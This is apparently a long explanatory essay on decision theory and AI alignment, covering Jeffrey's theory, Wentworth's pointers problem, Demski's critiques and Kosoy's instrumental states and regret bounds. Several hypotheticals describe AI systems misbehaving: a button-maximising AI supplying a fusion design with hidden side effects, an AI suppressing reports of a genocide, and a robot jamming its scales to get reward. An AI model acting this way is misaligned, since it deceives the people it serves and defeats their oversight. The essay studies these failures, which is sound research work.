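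They argue that Savage's theory fails both conditions. His agent assigns no probability to "I will choose this act", because acts are not among the states. She also has to rank every function from states to consequences, including absurd acts such as controlling a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. Jeffrey's theory meets both conditions. One reader replied that Savage's theory can be rich too if one stretches the meaning of "state" and "act". That seems right, but the absurd acts would remain.

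The authors don't claim to have solved every problem about agents who are part of the world they reason about. Herrmann thinks the framework needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see herself as in control of anything. Another reader asked what counts as a proposition an agent can "meaningfully consider". In an experiment that lasts several days and erases the agent's memory each night, "the money is in the first envelope today" may be true on one day and false on the next. The reader concluded that it has no probability. The authors answered that "today" first needs a precise meaning, a point similar to Kosoy's complaint about language.

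Austerity also creates a problem for any account of what people want. Suppose Mara is certain that nobody could forge a letter. "He is ill and the letter is cheerful" then has probability 0, so Jeffrey's theory doesn't rank it. Only that proposition separated Mara from the woman who wants cheerful letters, so the two now assign the same desirability to every proposition the theory ranks. Yet the other woman would hire a forger if she found out she was wrong about forgery, and Mara would not. People are seldom completely certain of such things, but even if Mara were, it would be strange to conclude that wanting her brother to be well was no different from wanting cheerful letters.

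### How finely to describe an outcome

The domain of a utility function can also be too coarse. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily can't decide between a red mug and a blue one, and buys the red one more or less arbitrarily. Someone then offers her £1 to swap, and she declines. If her utility ranges only over mugs and money, her choices are inconsistent, because she was indifferent between the mugs and now turns down a pound. If it also ranges over propositions such as "I give up a mug that I own", her choices make sense.

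The description of an outcome sometimes has to include what didn't happen. For example, winning nothing may be worse for someone who could have had a guaranteed prize. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory to propositions about what would have happened, so that a person with such preferences can still count as maximising desirability.

Redescription of this kind can reconcile any pattern of choice with expected utility theory. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, oppose using it to defend the theory, and they have also complained that redescription without limits makes the theory trivial. In 1991 Broome proposed limiting it by counting two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them.

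Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects this limit. Suppose Mara would pay to have her letters arrive on Tuesdays instead of Wednesdays, for no reason at all, and that this preference is irrational. Under Broome's rule, her utility function can't distinguish the two days, so paying violates expected utility theory. Schwarz would say that she is acting sensibly on a strange desire. If a utility function is supposed to represent what a person wants, Schwarz's description is better. He accepts the consequence that the theory on its own predicts nothing about behaviour, since whatever someone does, one can imagine that their only goal was to behave in exactly that way.

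It doesn't follow that an outcome has to be a complete world. *Separability*, another chapter of the same textbook, calls a proposition a concern if it settles everything a person ultimately cares about. Someone who wants only to be rich and to be famous has four concerns: being both, being only rich, being only famous, and being neither. If Mara cares only about her brother's health, "he is well" is a concern, and every more specific version of it is equally desirable to her.

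Changing the probabilities of the more specific versions of "he is well" would leave its desirability unchanged, so Broome goes too far in saying that no proposition in Bolker's framework has a utility independent of probability judgements. Concerns also help with a weakness in Jeffrey's theory as an account of what people want, which is that it assigns desirabilities to propositions about letters, brothers and particles alike without identifying which ones Mara wants for their own sake. Her concerns identify these, if she has any. Bolker's axioms don't guarantee that she does, since each further division of a proposition might reveal something else that matters to her.

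### When the concept refers to nothing

An empty concept causes no trouble in Jeffrey's theory while the person believes that it refers to something. Hans, who is convinced that there is a ghost in his attic, can rank "the ghost is quiet tonight" above "the ghost is noisy tonight" and choose where to sleep accordingly. Once he is certain that there is no ghost, both propositions have probability 0 and drop out of his ranking. He has lost nothing he wanted, since he would have preferred to have no ghost.

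Mara's case is harder. When she becomes certain that nobody has humours, "his humours are in balance" drops out of her preference ranking in the same way. Whether she still has a reason to send help depends on how she ranked two other propositions beforehand: "he is free of disease and nobody has humours", and "he is diseased and nobody has humours". If she preferred the first, she will go on wanting him to be free of disease, and if she was indifferent, she will stop caring. Bolker's axioms allow either. If she had never doubted the old books, both propositions had probability 0 and she had no ranking of them. She would have to decide what she had wanted all along, and the axioms don't determine the answer.

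Another difficulty is that Broome treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds where it is true. If ghosts and balanced humours are impossible, and not merely absent from the actual world, then "the ghost is quiet" and "his humours are in balance" are both true in no world, so they are the same proposition. But Hans and Mara want different things. One could keep the two apart by using sentences in each person's own language instead of sets of worlds. A doctor who wanted to help Mara would then know how much she wanted her brother's humours to be in balance compared with everything else, but would still have to work out what condition of his body, if any, she had been hoping for.

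## Utility over the concepts in a person's own model of the world

The doctor who wants to help Mara knows far more about the body than she does, but Mara states her wish in terms of her own model. The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks this is the normal situation for anyone who tries to help someone else. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that a person's utility function takes its inputs from that person's model of the world, and that some of those inputs may not exist outside it. De Blanc's agent had a similar difficulty when it replaced its model, but here the helper and the person being helped use different models at the same time.

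### The argument from latent variables

Wentworth treats the person as an ideal reasoner, so the difficulty doesn't depend on human irrationality. His argument has five premises:

1. A person has a causal model of the world, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and picks the act with the highest expected utility in that model.
2. Most of the variables are latent. Eyes register light and ears register vibrations, and the person infers trees, cars and other people from them. Atoms are latent too, since even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.
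3. The person's utility depends mostly on latent variables.
4. It depends on their true values, not on the person's estimates of them.
5. Some of these variables may correspond to nothing outside the model.

A helper therefore needs to know which functions of which variables, in the world or in the helper's own model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, if any do. This is Wentworth's full statement of the pointers problem, so named because a latent variable feels to the person like a pointer to a real thing. He adds that nobody has yet said exactly what "correspond" means.

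The first premise gives this formula for the expected utility of an act a:

EU(a) = E[u(X), given do(A = a)] = Σ P(x, given do(A = a)) × u(x)

X stands for all the variables in the model, and the probabilities P are the person's own. The notation do(A = a) means that the person sets the act herself, so the act is evidence only about its effects. If Mara usually sends help after hearing bad news, a stranger who learns that she has sent help has reason to think her brother is ill. Mara ignores that connection when she decides, and gets 0.9 as before.

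The fourth and fifth premises are compatible within the model, although they seem to conflict because a variable that corresponds to nothing has no true value. Mara's model contains a variable for her brother's condition. Her estimate of that variable is separate, and a forger could change it without changing the condition. The fourth premise only requires that u take the condition as its input. Wentworth gives the example of a customer who pays to have her name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque before launch, she won't get what she wanted, even though she will never find out.

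The conflict appears when somebody asks whether Mara's wish was actually satisfied. Wentworth calls this a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square root of a word. Mara's utility function takes states of the humours as input, but her brother's body has properties such as temperature and bacteria, and nothing in her model converts these into humours. The expected utility of 0.9 makes sense because u and P both come from her model, whereas "actual utility" would apply u to facts from outside it.

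Programmers often fix a type error by adding a conversion. If Mara wanted to know whether her brother was alive, anyone could supply the conversion without noticing. So the error shows only that a conversion is missing, and someone may still be able to provide it.

Behaviour alone can't establish the third premise, because Wentworth shows that one can always average out the latent variables:

u′(o, a) = E[u(X), given o and a]

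This second function ranges only over observations o and acts a, but it leads to the same choices. Mara's repaired function over letters is an example. The difference between u and u′ matters to a helper who knows something her model leaves out. Suppose her brother has a disease that makes him euphoric, so he writes cheerful letters when he is ill. Mara believes honest letters never mislead, so u′ gives 1 to a cheerful letter that follows real help. A helper who uses u and knows what "well" corresponds to can see that the letter is not evidence that he is well.

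### Caring about people one never thinks about

Nobody could calculate the true values of all the variables that matter to them, because a person's model has to fit inside a head, which is a tiny part of the world it represents. Wentworth's solution is lazy evaluation, a programming technique in which a program defines an infinite list, such as all the even numbers, by a rule and calculates only the entries it needs. Similarly, Mara's general knowledge of people lets her think about a stranger in Mumbai if a question about one comes up. Until then, the stranger is only implicit in her model.

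Utility can be lazy too. Suppose Mara's utility is a sum over people:

u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …

Let X₃ be her brother's condition, with f equal to 1 if he is well and 0 if he is ill. If her choice affects only him, sending help beats doing nothing by 0.3, whatever the other eight billion terms add up to. She needs only the difference between the acts to choose, so she can value the stranger's happiness all her life without ever thinking about the stranger. Wentworth believes most choices are like this, because any effect they have on distant people is lost in noise.

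The other terms cancel only because utility is a sum. If Mara cared about equality, so that a gain for her brother counted for less when others were worse off, she would need at least a rough idea of how they were doing.

Lazy evaluation also means that a person's choices reveal little about what she values. A reader of Wentworth's essay suggested inferring how much someone values strangers from acts such as donations to charity. Wentworth replied that people can value the happiness of those they can hardly affect, such as prisoners in North Korea, and that choices carry too little information anyway. If Mara can give a dollar to one of a hundred people and picks the third, she shows that she ranks that option first, but not how she ranks the other 99. The reader answered that even small acts count, such as voting for politicians who might help the prisoners. Such a vote may show that someone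 cares about the prisoners, but not how much. Another reader thought that rich people's tiny donations prove they don't value the happiness of strangers. The donations do suggest that most people give strangers a small weight compared with their own comfort, but a small weight is enough for Wentworth's argument.

### The hidden genocide

A powerful helper may change many things at once, and people have little practice comparing outcomes that differ so much. In Wentworth's example, an AI system asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures, and the person overlooks a genocide in a country that the pictures barely show. The pictures of some other worlds include mass graves, mostly in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system may conclude that the person objects to seeing mass graves in the news, and choose a future in which nobody reports the killing.

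The system could instead describe its possible acts and ask the person to rank those. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth gives three reasons why this would fail. The person can't work out all the effects of a complicated act. Even with unlimited time, her model might predict them wrongly. And her model may have no place for the act, as a premodern person's had none for genetic engineering. Mara can reject the forger because she understands forgery, but she couldn't judge antibiotics if she understood illness only in terms of humours.

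The person's concept of genocide refers to something real, and her wish is clear. Her only mistake is a false belief about one country, which better information could correct without changing what she wants. The case therefore supports the fourth premise, that people care about how things really are, but not the fifth.

### The ghosts of one's ancestors

Wentworth illustrates the fifth premise with ghosts. Some readers saw no difficulty in the example, because if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy. In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski accepts this reply and then makes the example harder in stages.

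Suppose a woman and nearly everyone she knows try to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy. The ghosts are their reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. If she learns there are no ghosts, she loses the justification for much of how she lives. Even so, her present beliefs might determine how she would react, and a helper who understood her well enough could act on that.

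In Demski's final version, she wouldn't trust her own reaction. She might keep her values and drop only her explanation of them. She might drop every value she had explained by ghosts, and be left with things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might try to separate what she would have valued anyway from what her belief in ghosts had distorted. Demski thinks she would need philosophical help to decide.

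If she had never considered a world without ghosts, her old preferences give no guidance, as with Mara's humours. Even if she had considered one, Demski's final version is awkward, because u may assign such worlds numbers she would reject.

One reader proposed that the helper do whatever would please the ghosts if they existed. This might suit someone who would never stop believing in them, and burning incense costs little. For anyone else, it repeats the mistake of bleeding Mara's brother because of a theory she thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Another reader pointed out that people may burn incense for the ghosts, to fit in, or because they like it. A helper who only watched them couldn't tell who would want to stop if they learned that the ghosts don't exist.

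### Depression as one condition or several

Unlike "ghost", "depression" plainly refers to something, but it may not be a single thing. People often talk as though one hidden condition causes low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and the rest. According to Demski's follow-up, many psychologists think that these symptoms reinforce one another, with no further condition behind them. A model with one hidden cause is easier to remember and use, because it needs only five links for five symptoms, while a model that links every pair needs ten. But someone who takes the simpler model literally believes that the condition exists in addition to the symptoms, and may care about the condition itself.

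The two models can lead to different choices of treatment. If a hidden condition causes both poor sleep and low mood, a pill that acts only on sleep will not improve the low mood. If the symptoms reinforce each other, better sleep may improve mood as well. Someone who believes in the hidden condition might refuse the pill because it treats only a symptom, even if it is the best treatment available.

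Demski imagines a helper that understands all the symptoms of depression and the links between them but has no concept of depression itself. It could convince people that their depression was gone, which would be like forging letters, or it could adopt their model and treat their depression badly. Wentworth would translate people's concept of depression into the helper's model. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the helper should recognise this instead of using the least bad one. His own proposal starts from what would convince a person that someone else was a better judge of depression than she was.

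If a treatment relieves every symptom of depression, people get what they wanted whether or not there is a hidden condition behind the symptoms. The choice is harder when one treatment restores sleep and another improves mood. If there is a hidden condition, there is a fact about which treatment leaves the patient less depressed. Otherwise, once the patient knows how each treatment affects each symptom, she has to decide which symptoms matter more to her.

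Mara's "well" could be any of these kinds of concept. If it means only balanced humours, as her old books define it, it refers to nothing, like "ghost", and she has to decide what she wants instead. If it means whatever condition normally lets people get up, eat and work, it refers to something real that she has misdescribed, much as people once described whales as fish, and a doctor can simply correct her description. That condition may also turn out to be several conditions that can occur separately, as with depression, and then the doctor may have to ask Mara which of them matters most to her.

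### Would an intelligent helper simply understand?

One reader objected that a highly intelligent AI will know what people mean by their words, and even what wiser versions of them would want those words to refer to. Wentworth replied that understanding isn't enough. Suppose training has produced an AI that tries to maximise how often someone presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with side effects that they are unlikely to notice until they have pressed the button.

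The reader answered that this is a problem of motivation. Someone could talk to an alien about happiness until the two shared the concept, and the alien might still not care whether humans were happy. Wentworth agreed that a shared concept wouldn't make the alien care, but said the people directing it must also be able to specify the right concept. If the alien obeys commands, the command has to cover everything important that the alien wouldn't guess, and if it learns from examples, the people directing it have to reward the right thing.

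This matters for building a helper, but the reader was right to treat it as a separate problem, because what Mara wants doesn't depend on whether anyone can motivate an alien to provide it. Another participant gave a better reason for doubt, that an expert's concept may differ from an ordinary person's. An expert might think of a fusion generator only as an efficient way to produce fusion, while the customer assumes it has safety features.

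A later commenter pointed out that language models already correctly interpret "pass the butter" as a request for the butter on the table. This is strong evidence that a system can learn ordinary concepts from human language, but it helps less with concepts that the speakers themselves haven't settled. A system that perfectly interpreted what Mara meant by balanced humours, and recognised that nobody has them, would still have to find out what to do for her brother.

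### Values that are vague or plural

Some people doubt that there is a single set of human values to find. One commenter compared human values to fractions that approximate pi. The number 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer, and 355/113 is closer still, but none is the true approximation. In the same way, we can describe a person as wanting different things at different levels of detail, and the best description depends on its purpose.

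Wentworth replied with the example of a robot whose utility function he programmed. An observer could ascribe other goals to its circuits, but "the utility function I wrote" still refers to one thing. This comparison is weak because nobody wrote Mara's utility function.

His other, more convincing reply is to represent unsettled preferences by a set of utility functions, and rank one option above another only if every function in the set does. Mara's set might contain one function for freedom from disease, one for feeling healthy and one for being able to work. If help improves all three, it ranks above forgery. A painkiller that leaves the disease untouched may be neither better nor worse than a cure with unpleasant side effects. All three functions take latent variables as inputs, so the pointers problem remains.

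*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, an essay from 2024, treats a person's values as latent too. It compares them to an object in a computer-generated video. The object doesn't exist anywhere, but viewers can recognise it from one moment to the next and notice a scratch they had missed. The brain's reward signals correspond to the screen, and a person uses them as evidence about what she values. Someone who thought she wanted power might find that she was squeamish about trampling on others to get it, and conclude that she had been wrong about her values. But if having children changes the signals for years, it makes more sense to say that her values have changed.

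According to the essay, a person's values are real exactly to the extent that a consistent set of values compactly summarizes her reward signals. The essay concedes that there may be no such summary, in which case the sceptic is right. But to find one, we must first decide which signals to trust. The essay treats the rush from a drug as a faulty signal, but a reader objected that some people think the drug is wonderful and readily say they want it. We can't tell from the signals alone whether those people are mistaken.

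### Losing one concept

People who stop believing in ghosts usually still want most of what they wanted before. A reader of Demski's follow-up argued that this is to be expected because a person has many separate motives and few of them depend on ghosts. For example, someone who protects her family because she loves them will keep protecting them.

In another discussion, Demski explained that ghosts are an example of a wider worry. Hardly any of the things people value are basic in physics, so an AI system might predict the world well with completely different concepts. A reader answered that people can want more tables or happiness even if neither is basic, and that only an extreme sceptic would think hardly any such concepts could survive in a more accurate picture of the world. The system could adjust them in ways that people would endorse. Demski agreed, and said he was worried about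 AI designs that wouldn't do this. The fifth premise therefore seems to seriously threaten only a few concepts, though for someone like the woman with the ancestors, many others may depend on those few.

### Values in how a person divides up possibilities

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argued in 2024 that values can also survive in the questions a person asks when making a choice. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely followed its laws. Masha is now an atheist and sees no significance in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans a meal. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might eat something different. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life.

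Masha's question depends on what Aronowitz calls a state space, a division of possible acts and outcomes into a manageable number of kinds. One might think this division only reflects a person's values. That would be true of a robot whose designers first gave it the goal of escaping from hedge mazes quickly, and then chose the best map for it to use:

value of a map = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

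The ways people divide up the world have other sources too. In a 2018 study by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key when they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when the direction of movement changed, which is where French tends to use a new verb. Aronowitz adds that divisions stored in memory are slow to change, and that revising them whenever a person's values changed would take a lot of effort.

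This is good evidence that people's current goals don't fully determine how they divide up possibilities. It is much weaker evidence that the divisions are themselves values, since starting a new event at a turn doesn't obviously express a preference. Aronowitz also knows of no experiment that tests whether abandoned values survive in this way.

Aronowitz defends her view partly by what it can explain. In one example, Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single with double panes and chooses double, which are slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but doesn't think to sort the windows by coating. The usual view is that Hamza fully values birds and planned badly. Aronowitz would say that if he regularly overlooks such things, he is ambivalent, and could resolve the conflict either by planning better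 or by caring less about birds.

If Hamza would be grateful for a reminder about coatings, the usual view seems better. Masha's case is less clear. If a dish that mixed meat and dairy would make her uneasy, she has probably kept some of the old value, but if she would eat it without thinking about it, her question may just be a habit.

Aronowitz limits her claim to agents who can't consider everything. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of an act is the same however one divides up the possibilities. But ordinary people evaluate only a few variables at a time, as Wentworth's account of lazy evaluation implies, so their choices depend partly on which variables come to mind. A helper who planned Masha's meals by asking the same questions she does would keep meat and dairy apart, even though she says she no longer cares about separating them.

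## How a learner can pursue things it cannot observe

Wentworth gives the person a single causal model of the world. But Mara wanted her brother to be well even while she was still learning how illness works and which kinds of help do any good. In a review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy says its main omission is that the person is a learner, so her model is better seen as a prior over many possible models. Kosoy has proposed two ways to define what such a learner wants when she can't observe it. Both have to account for hidden things that nobody can learn about at all.

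### Two couriers

Suppose Mara's brother can no longer write. Each month she can send his medicine with one of two couriers. One always delivers it and the other always throws it away, and she will never find out which is which. Her brother is well in the months when he gets the medicine and ill in the others. Each month he is well is worth 1 to her, and each month he is ill is worth 0. She thinks the two couriers are equally likely to be the honest one.

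Whatever Mara does, she can expect 0.5 units a month. Somebody who knew which courier was honest would get 1, so she loses half a unit a month forever. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with the same structure, in which two hypotheses disagree about which of two actions leads to the rewarded state, and every observation is the same. None of Mara's mistakes is permanent, because the honest courier is available again every month, but she never gets any information about which courier that is.

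The half unit a month is her regret, which is how much less she obtains than an agent that knew the true environment from the start would. Learning theorists usually want the average regret per step to shrink towards zero as the agent plans for a longer future, but here it never does.

One might try to avoid the problem by replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has done and seen:

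ER(history) = E[reward of the present state, given the history]

Mara's repaired function over letters worked this way. Any plan has the same expected utility under her prior as before, because averaging the reward within each history and then across histories gives the same result as averaging it all at once.

The replacement doesn't preserve regret. In the courier case, ER is 0.5 after every history, so even an agent that knew which courier was honest would have to score the results as if it didn't know, and would get 0.5 a month. Mara's regret would therefore be zero, even though she has learned nothing. Kosoy adds that the replacement usually makes the reward function more complicated, which can make good plans much harder to compute.

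Mara can still want her brother to get the medicine. If a third courier offered a 0.6 chance of delivery, she would choose him. But she loses any guarantee that experience will help her.

### Instrumental states

Kosoy attributes the difficulty to assigning rewards to states that are only labels in a model. She proposes assigning rewards to instrumental states instead. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities, for each way the agent could act from then on, of everything it would observe. If two states in a model give the same probabilities for every way of acting, they are the same instrumental state.

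She builds instrumental states one step at a time. There is only one zero-step state, since it predicts nothing. For each action, a state with n + 1 steps gives the probability of each possible next observation and the n-step state that would follow that observation. An infinite instrumental state predicts the whole future in this way.

For a one-step example, suppose a doctor has only enough of the brother's blood for one of two tests. The state is then a pair of numbers (p, q), where p is the probability that the first test would come out clear and q is the probability that the second would. The possible states fill a square.

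A reward function R on these states has to be continuous and affine. Affine means that the reward for a mixture of two states is the same mixture of their rewards:

R(k × s + (1 − k) × t) = k × R(s) + (1 − k) × R(t)

In the square, for example, the state (0.5, 0.5) could be an even lottery between (1, 1) and (0, 0), or between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since the doctor can run only one test, no experiment can distinguish the two lotteries. A reward of 1 if both tests would come out clear, and 0 otherwise, would make the first lottery worth 0.5 and the second worth 0, so the definition excludes this reward. The definition allows every reward of the form c + a × p + b × q. If there were enough blood for both tests, the lotteries would be different two-step states, and Mara could prefer the first.

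Wyeth and Hutter require utility over histories to be continuous, and here the same condition applies to the agent's future. It excludes, for example, a reward for a light coming on eventually, however late.

The central theorem connects these rewards to experiments, which are ways of acting that are certain to end in any environment, with a score for each possible outcome. The expected score of any experiment with bounded scores is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state in which it starts. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 is the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2. For example, if the reward is (p + q)/2, the doctor can toss a coin to choose a test, then score 1 if that test comes out clear and 0 otherwise. A single run may be misleading, but the average score over many runs from the same state approaches the reward.

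The experiment may also ruin what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent called Clippy that wants paperclips and controls a machine inside a closed box by pulling levers. Clippy can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machine move wildly and spoil whatever it has made. So Clippy must keep the shutter closed most of the time, and most of its paperclips exist when it can't see them.

This definition also avoids ontological crises. Each state of a model that predicts observations corresponds to an instrumental state, so the reward function applies to a new model without translation. However, somebody has to write the reward in terms of possible observations, and people don't think of a brother's health that way. Kosoy suggests starting with a reward on one familiar model and extending it to all instrumental states, perhaps by choosing the extension with the shortest program. She leaves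 the details open and sees no reason to expect de Blanc's translation method to give an affine function.

### Gold and silver balls

In an example from Kosoy, a robot has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier. The robot can observe everything about the present state except what it is worth, and it can find that out by weighing a ball.

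Suppose the robot earns 1 for each ball it puts in the right bin, has time for 1,000 balls, and at first thinks either metal is equally likely to be the heavier. If it guesses and never checks, it gets every ball right or every ball wrong, with an expected total of 500. If it spends the time of ten balls on weighing, it earns 990. With time for 100,000 balls, weighing still lowers the total by 10, while guessing lowers it by 50,000 on average. Nobody can ever run a test like this weighing on Mara's couriers.

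Kosoy proves a general bound for learners that can see which state they are in but don't know what the states lead to or what they are worth. For a learner that plans about N steps ahead, average regret per step falls at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of N, apart from a logarithmic factor. When the learner can see the reward, the corresponding bound uses the square root of N instead.

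A rough calculation gives the same cube root. Suppose each experiment costs one step's reward, and that after m experiments the agent's remaining uncertainty costs it about 1/√m per step. Over N steps it loses about

m + N/√m

If N is a million and the agent runs 10,000 experiments, it loses 10,000 in reward on the experiments and another 10,000 through mistakes, an average of 0.02 per step. With only 100 experiments, it would lose 100,000 through mistakes. If the agent could see the reward, it would get information while earning, so it could learn faster.

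The bound averages over the agent's prior, and it gets worse if experiments take longer or the possible reward functions are more varied. It also assumes there are no traps, meaning actions with permanent bad effects. It describes only the long run because it leaves out a term that eventually becomes negligible but could be large in a realistic world with very many states. In 2016 David Krueger and colleagues had studied learners that could give up a fixed amount of reward to see the reward immediately. Kosoy's experiments are more general because they can take many steps and the amount of reward given up can vary.

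Even so, experiments don't rule out wireheading. If the reward depends only on what a particular pair of scales would show, the robot can jam the scales, which changes the instrumental state to one where it receives full reward. A better experiment would first check that the scales worked. Instrumental states can represent the difference between a heavy ball and jammed scales if some test would reveal it, but the designer still has to choose a reward function that depends on that difference.

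### Betrayal, undetectable differences and death

Nozick's deceived person never hires a detective, but a detective would have found out about the partner's affairs. The instrumental state includes what the person would observe after hiring one, so it differs from the state of someone whose partner is faithful, and the reward can differ too. This is a clear advantage over utility functions that range only over experiences or histories. It also doesn't matter if all traces later disappear, because the person has already received less reward for the years when the affairs could have been discovered.

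However, the answer depends on what the agent can do. Suppose that once Mara hires the forger, he will intercept her letters forever, and she can neither travel nor send anyone else. From then on, her brother's condition makes no difference to anything she could observe, so the model has to assign the same reward whether he is well or ill. It can make that reward low enough for her to refuse the forger. But it can't represent her hope, once she is cut off, that her brother is well. People do seem to keep such hopes when they can no longer check them.

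Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity whose results she never sees. The people she helps still exist, and someone could measure how they are doing. Kosoy contrasts them with a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition affect nothing. The model gives Alice no reason to care about the monster, which counts in the model's favour.

Other undetectable differences are harder to dismiss. Suppose a being could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing. Many people would care a great deal whether an old friend was such a being, even though no experiment could tell them. Because a learner can't find out whether the friend feels anything, there is good reason to leave this concern out of a theorem about regret, but that isn't evidence that nobody has it.

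Death causes a different problem, because the model assumes that observations never stop. The simplest fix is to add a special observation that the agent receives forever after it dies. Everything that could happen after its death then becomes one instrumental state with one fixed reward. Kosoy considers a robot bodyguard that can save its client only by blocking the bullets with its body. Suppose each step is worth 1 while the client lives and 0 after the client dies, but a constant d once the robot is destroyed, whether or not the client lives. If d is 0, the robot has no reason to block the bullets. If d is above 0, it blocks them, but it would also rather be destroyed in vain alongside the client than survive alone. No value of d gives it a reason to sacrifice itself only when that would help. The same problem arises with Mara's life insurance, since she wants the insurer to pay after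 her death.

Kosoy considers three other approaches:

- The agent could imagine that it will go on observing the world after death but be unable to act. An AI connected to a camera might come to expect this if the simplest program that predicts its video also generates video from after its shutdown. She considers this too fragile to rely on.
- The theory could allow many dead states that look the same but have different rewards. This lets the agent care about what happens after its death, but gives up the regret bound.
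- An outside advisor could tell the agent which traps to avoid and which deaths are worthwhile.

For the last approach, Kosoy had already proved a regret bound in a related setting where only the advisor sees the reward. She thinks a similar result is plausible for death, and speculates that people who die for others may be following this kind of advice from their society. That could explain how somebody learns to value such a death, but it would be an odd account of what they want, because Mara buys insurance for her brother's sake and would probably do so even if everyone around her thought it foolish.

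### A fixed model with room for many theories

Kosoy's second proposal, in her review of Wentworth's essay, starts from the concepts in which a person states her wishes. A fixed model contains those concepts and carries the reward, but leaves most facts about how the world works open. Each hypothesis in the person's prior then fills in details, and comes with a map from its own states to those of the fixed model. If r is the reward in the fixed model and ι is the map, the reward of a detailed state s is

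R(s) = r(ι(s))

Suppose Mara's fixed model has two states, "well" with reward 1 and "unwell" with reward 0. If her brother is unwell, sending medicine or food will make him well by next month with a probability between 0.05 and 0.9. If he is well, he will stay well with a probability of at least 0.5. The model does not specify what he writes in his letters.

One medical theory fills this in with four conditions:

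| Condition | Maps to | Probability he is well next month, after medicine | The same, after food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Well | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Carrier without symptoms | Well | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Infection | Unwell | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Anaemia | Unwell | 0.10 | 0.70 |

We can check that the theory fits by taking its predictions for each condition and act and replacing every condition with "well" or "unwell". The resulting probabilities must lie within the fixed model's ranges, and here they all do. If the fixed model had set the probability that medicine works at exactly 0.5, neither infection nor anaemia would fit, and Mara could never learn the difference between them. This is why Kosoy uses sets of probability distributions in the fixed model.

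Mara can now learn and act on what she learns. Suppose she knows her brother is unwell and thinks infection and anaemia are equally likely. Food then gives him a 0.5 chance of being well next month, and medicine gives him 0.45. If his next letter mentions a fever and she raises the probability of infection to 0.8, medicine gives him a 0.66 chance and food only 0.38. She therefore switches from food to medicine, although her reward function hasn't changed.

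The humoral theory can be another hypothesis in the same prior, with balanced humours mapped to "well". As evidence accumulates, Mara can give up the old theory for the new one while still wanting the same thing. This is the best answer so far to how she could have wanted something real while believing a false theory of it. But it only works if her deepest concept was "well" in a sense that both theories could describe. If the fixed model contained humours, something in the new theory would have to correspond to them.

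A hypothesis may leave some things open. If a theory puts the probability that medicine cures infection only between 0.4 and 0.8, an infra-Bayesian agent judges the medicine by the worst case, 0.4. Demski worried that an agent with so much uncertainty about the details of the world would fear any unusual experiment because it might destroy everything. Kosoy replied that only the fixed model has the full uncertainty and that the hypotheses in the prior are narrower. The medical theory gives Mara a reason to prefer one kind of help to the other. She would have no such reason if she used the fixed model alone, because she could then count on no more than 0.05 from either.

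The maps bring back the problem of the two couriers. Another hypothesis could make the same predictions about letters but map the symptomless carrier to "unwell". If the fixed model allows both maps, no observation will favour one over the other. With even odds between them, being a carrier is worth 0.5, and it isn't clear what fact the uncertainty is about. Kosoy acknowledges that she doesn't know what guarantees to expect when hypotheses are indistinguishable in this way. A stricter fixed model would allow fewer maps but would also be more likely to exclude the truth.

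Demski also doubted that people have one clear set of concepts to which they attach value. Someone may see the world partly as an economist does and partly as a hippie does, and reconciling the two views could take philosophical work that never ends. Kosoy thinks a fixed concept of a person, for example, must exist, although nobody could write it out. She also treats human preferences as only partly coherent and changing over time, and thinks an AI system should learn how they change instead of deriving the changes from principles of rationality. That is reasonable, but it means the fixed model describes an idealised agent better than it describes most people.

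### A helper that uses Mara's prior

A helper could serve Mara by combining her utility function with its own, better beliefs. Kosoy, following Demski, argues that it should use her prior as well, because then it is rational from her point of view to let it act. Demski's example is an AI system that has a perfect copy of someone's utility function but believes the moon is made of blue cheese. The person would have no reason to trust its plans. Using the person's prior loses nothing if they do have good reason to trust the system's beliefs, because a system that reasoned from that prior would come to trust those beliefs too.

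Kosoy argues that a helper with Mara's prior and utility function can do better than she does, even if she already acts almost perfectly by both, because it can observe and do different things. Suppose Mara thinks infection and anaemia equally likely and has no further information. Her best choice is to send food, which has a 0.5 chance of success. A doctor who shares her prior but can test her brother's blood will send medicine for infection and food for anaemia. His chance of success is the average of 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.75.

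A helper may also think better than Mara, which Kosoy treats as a special case of having better equipment. The helper has a programmable computer, and the results it calculates count as observations. Suppose a short formula predicts the disease correctly but takes too long to calculate, while a long formula gives the same answers quickly. The helper would need an enormous number of patients to discover the long formula from cases alone. It can instead learn the short formula from a few patients and use the computer in its spare time to establish that the two always agree.

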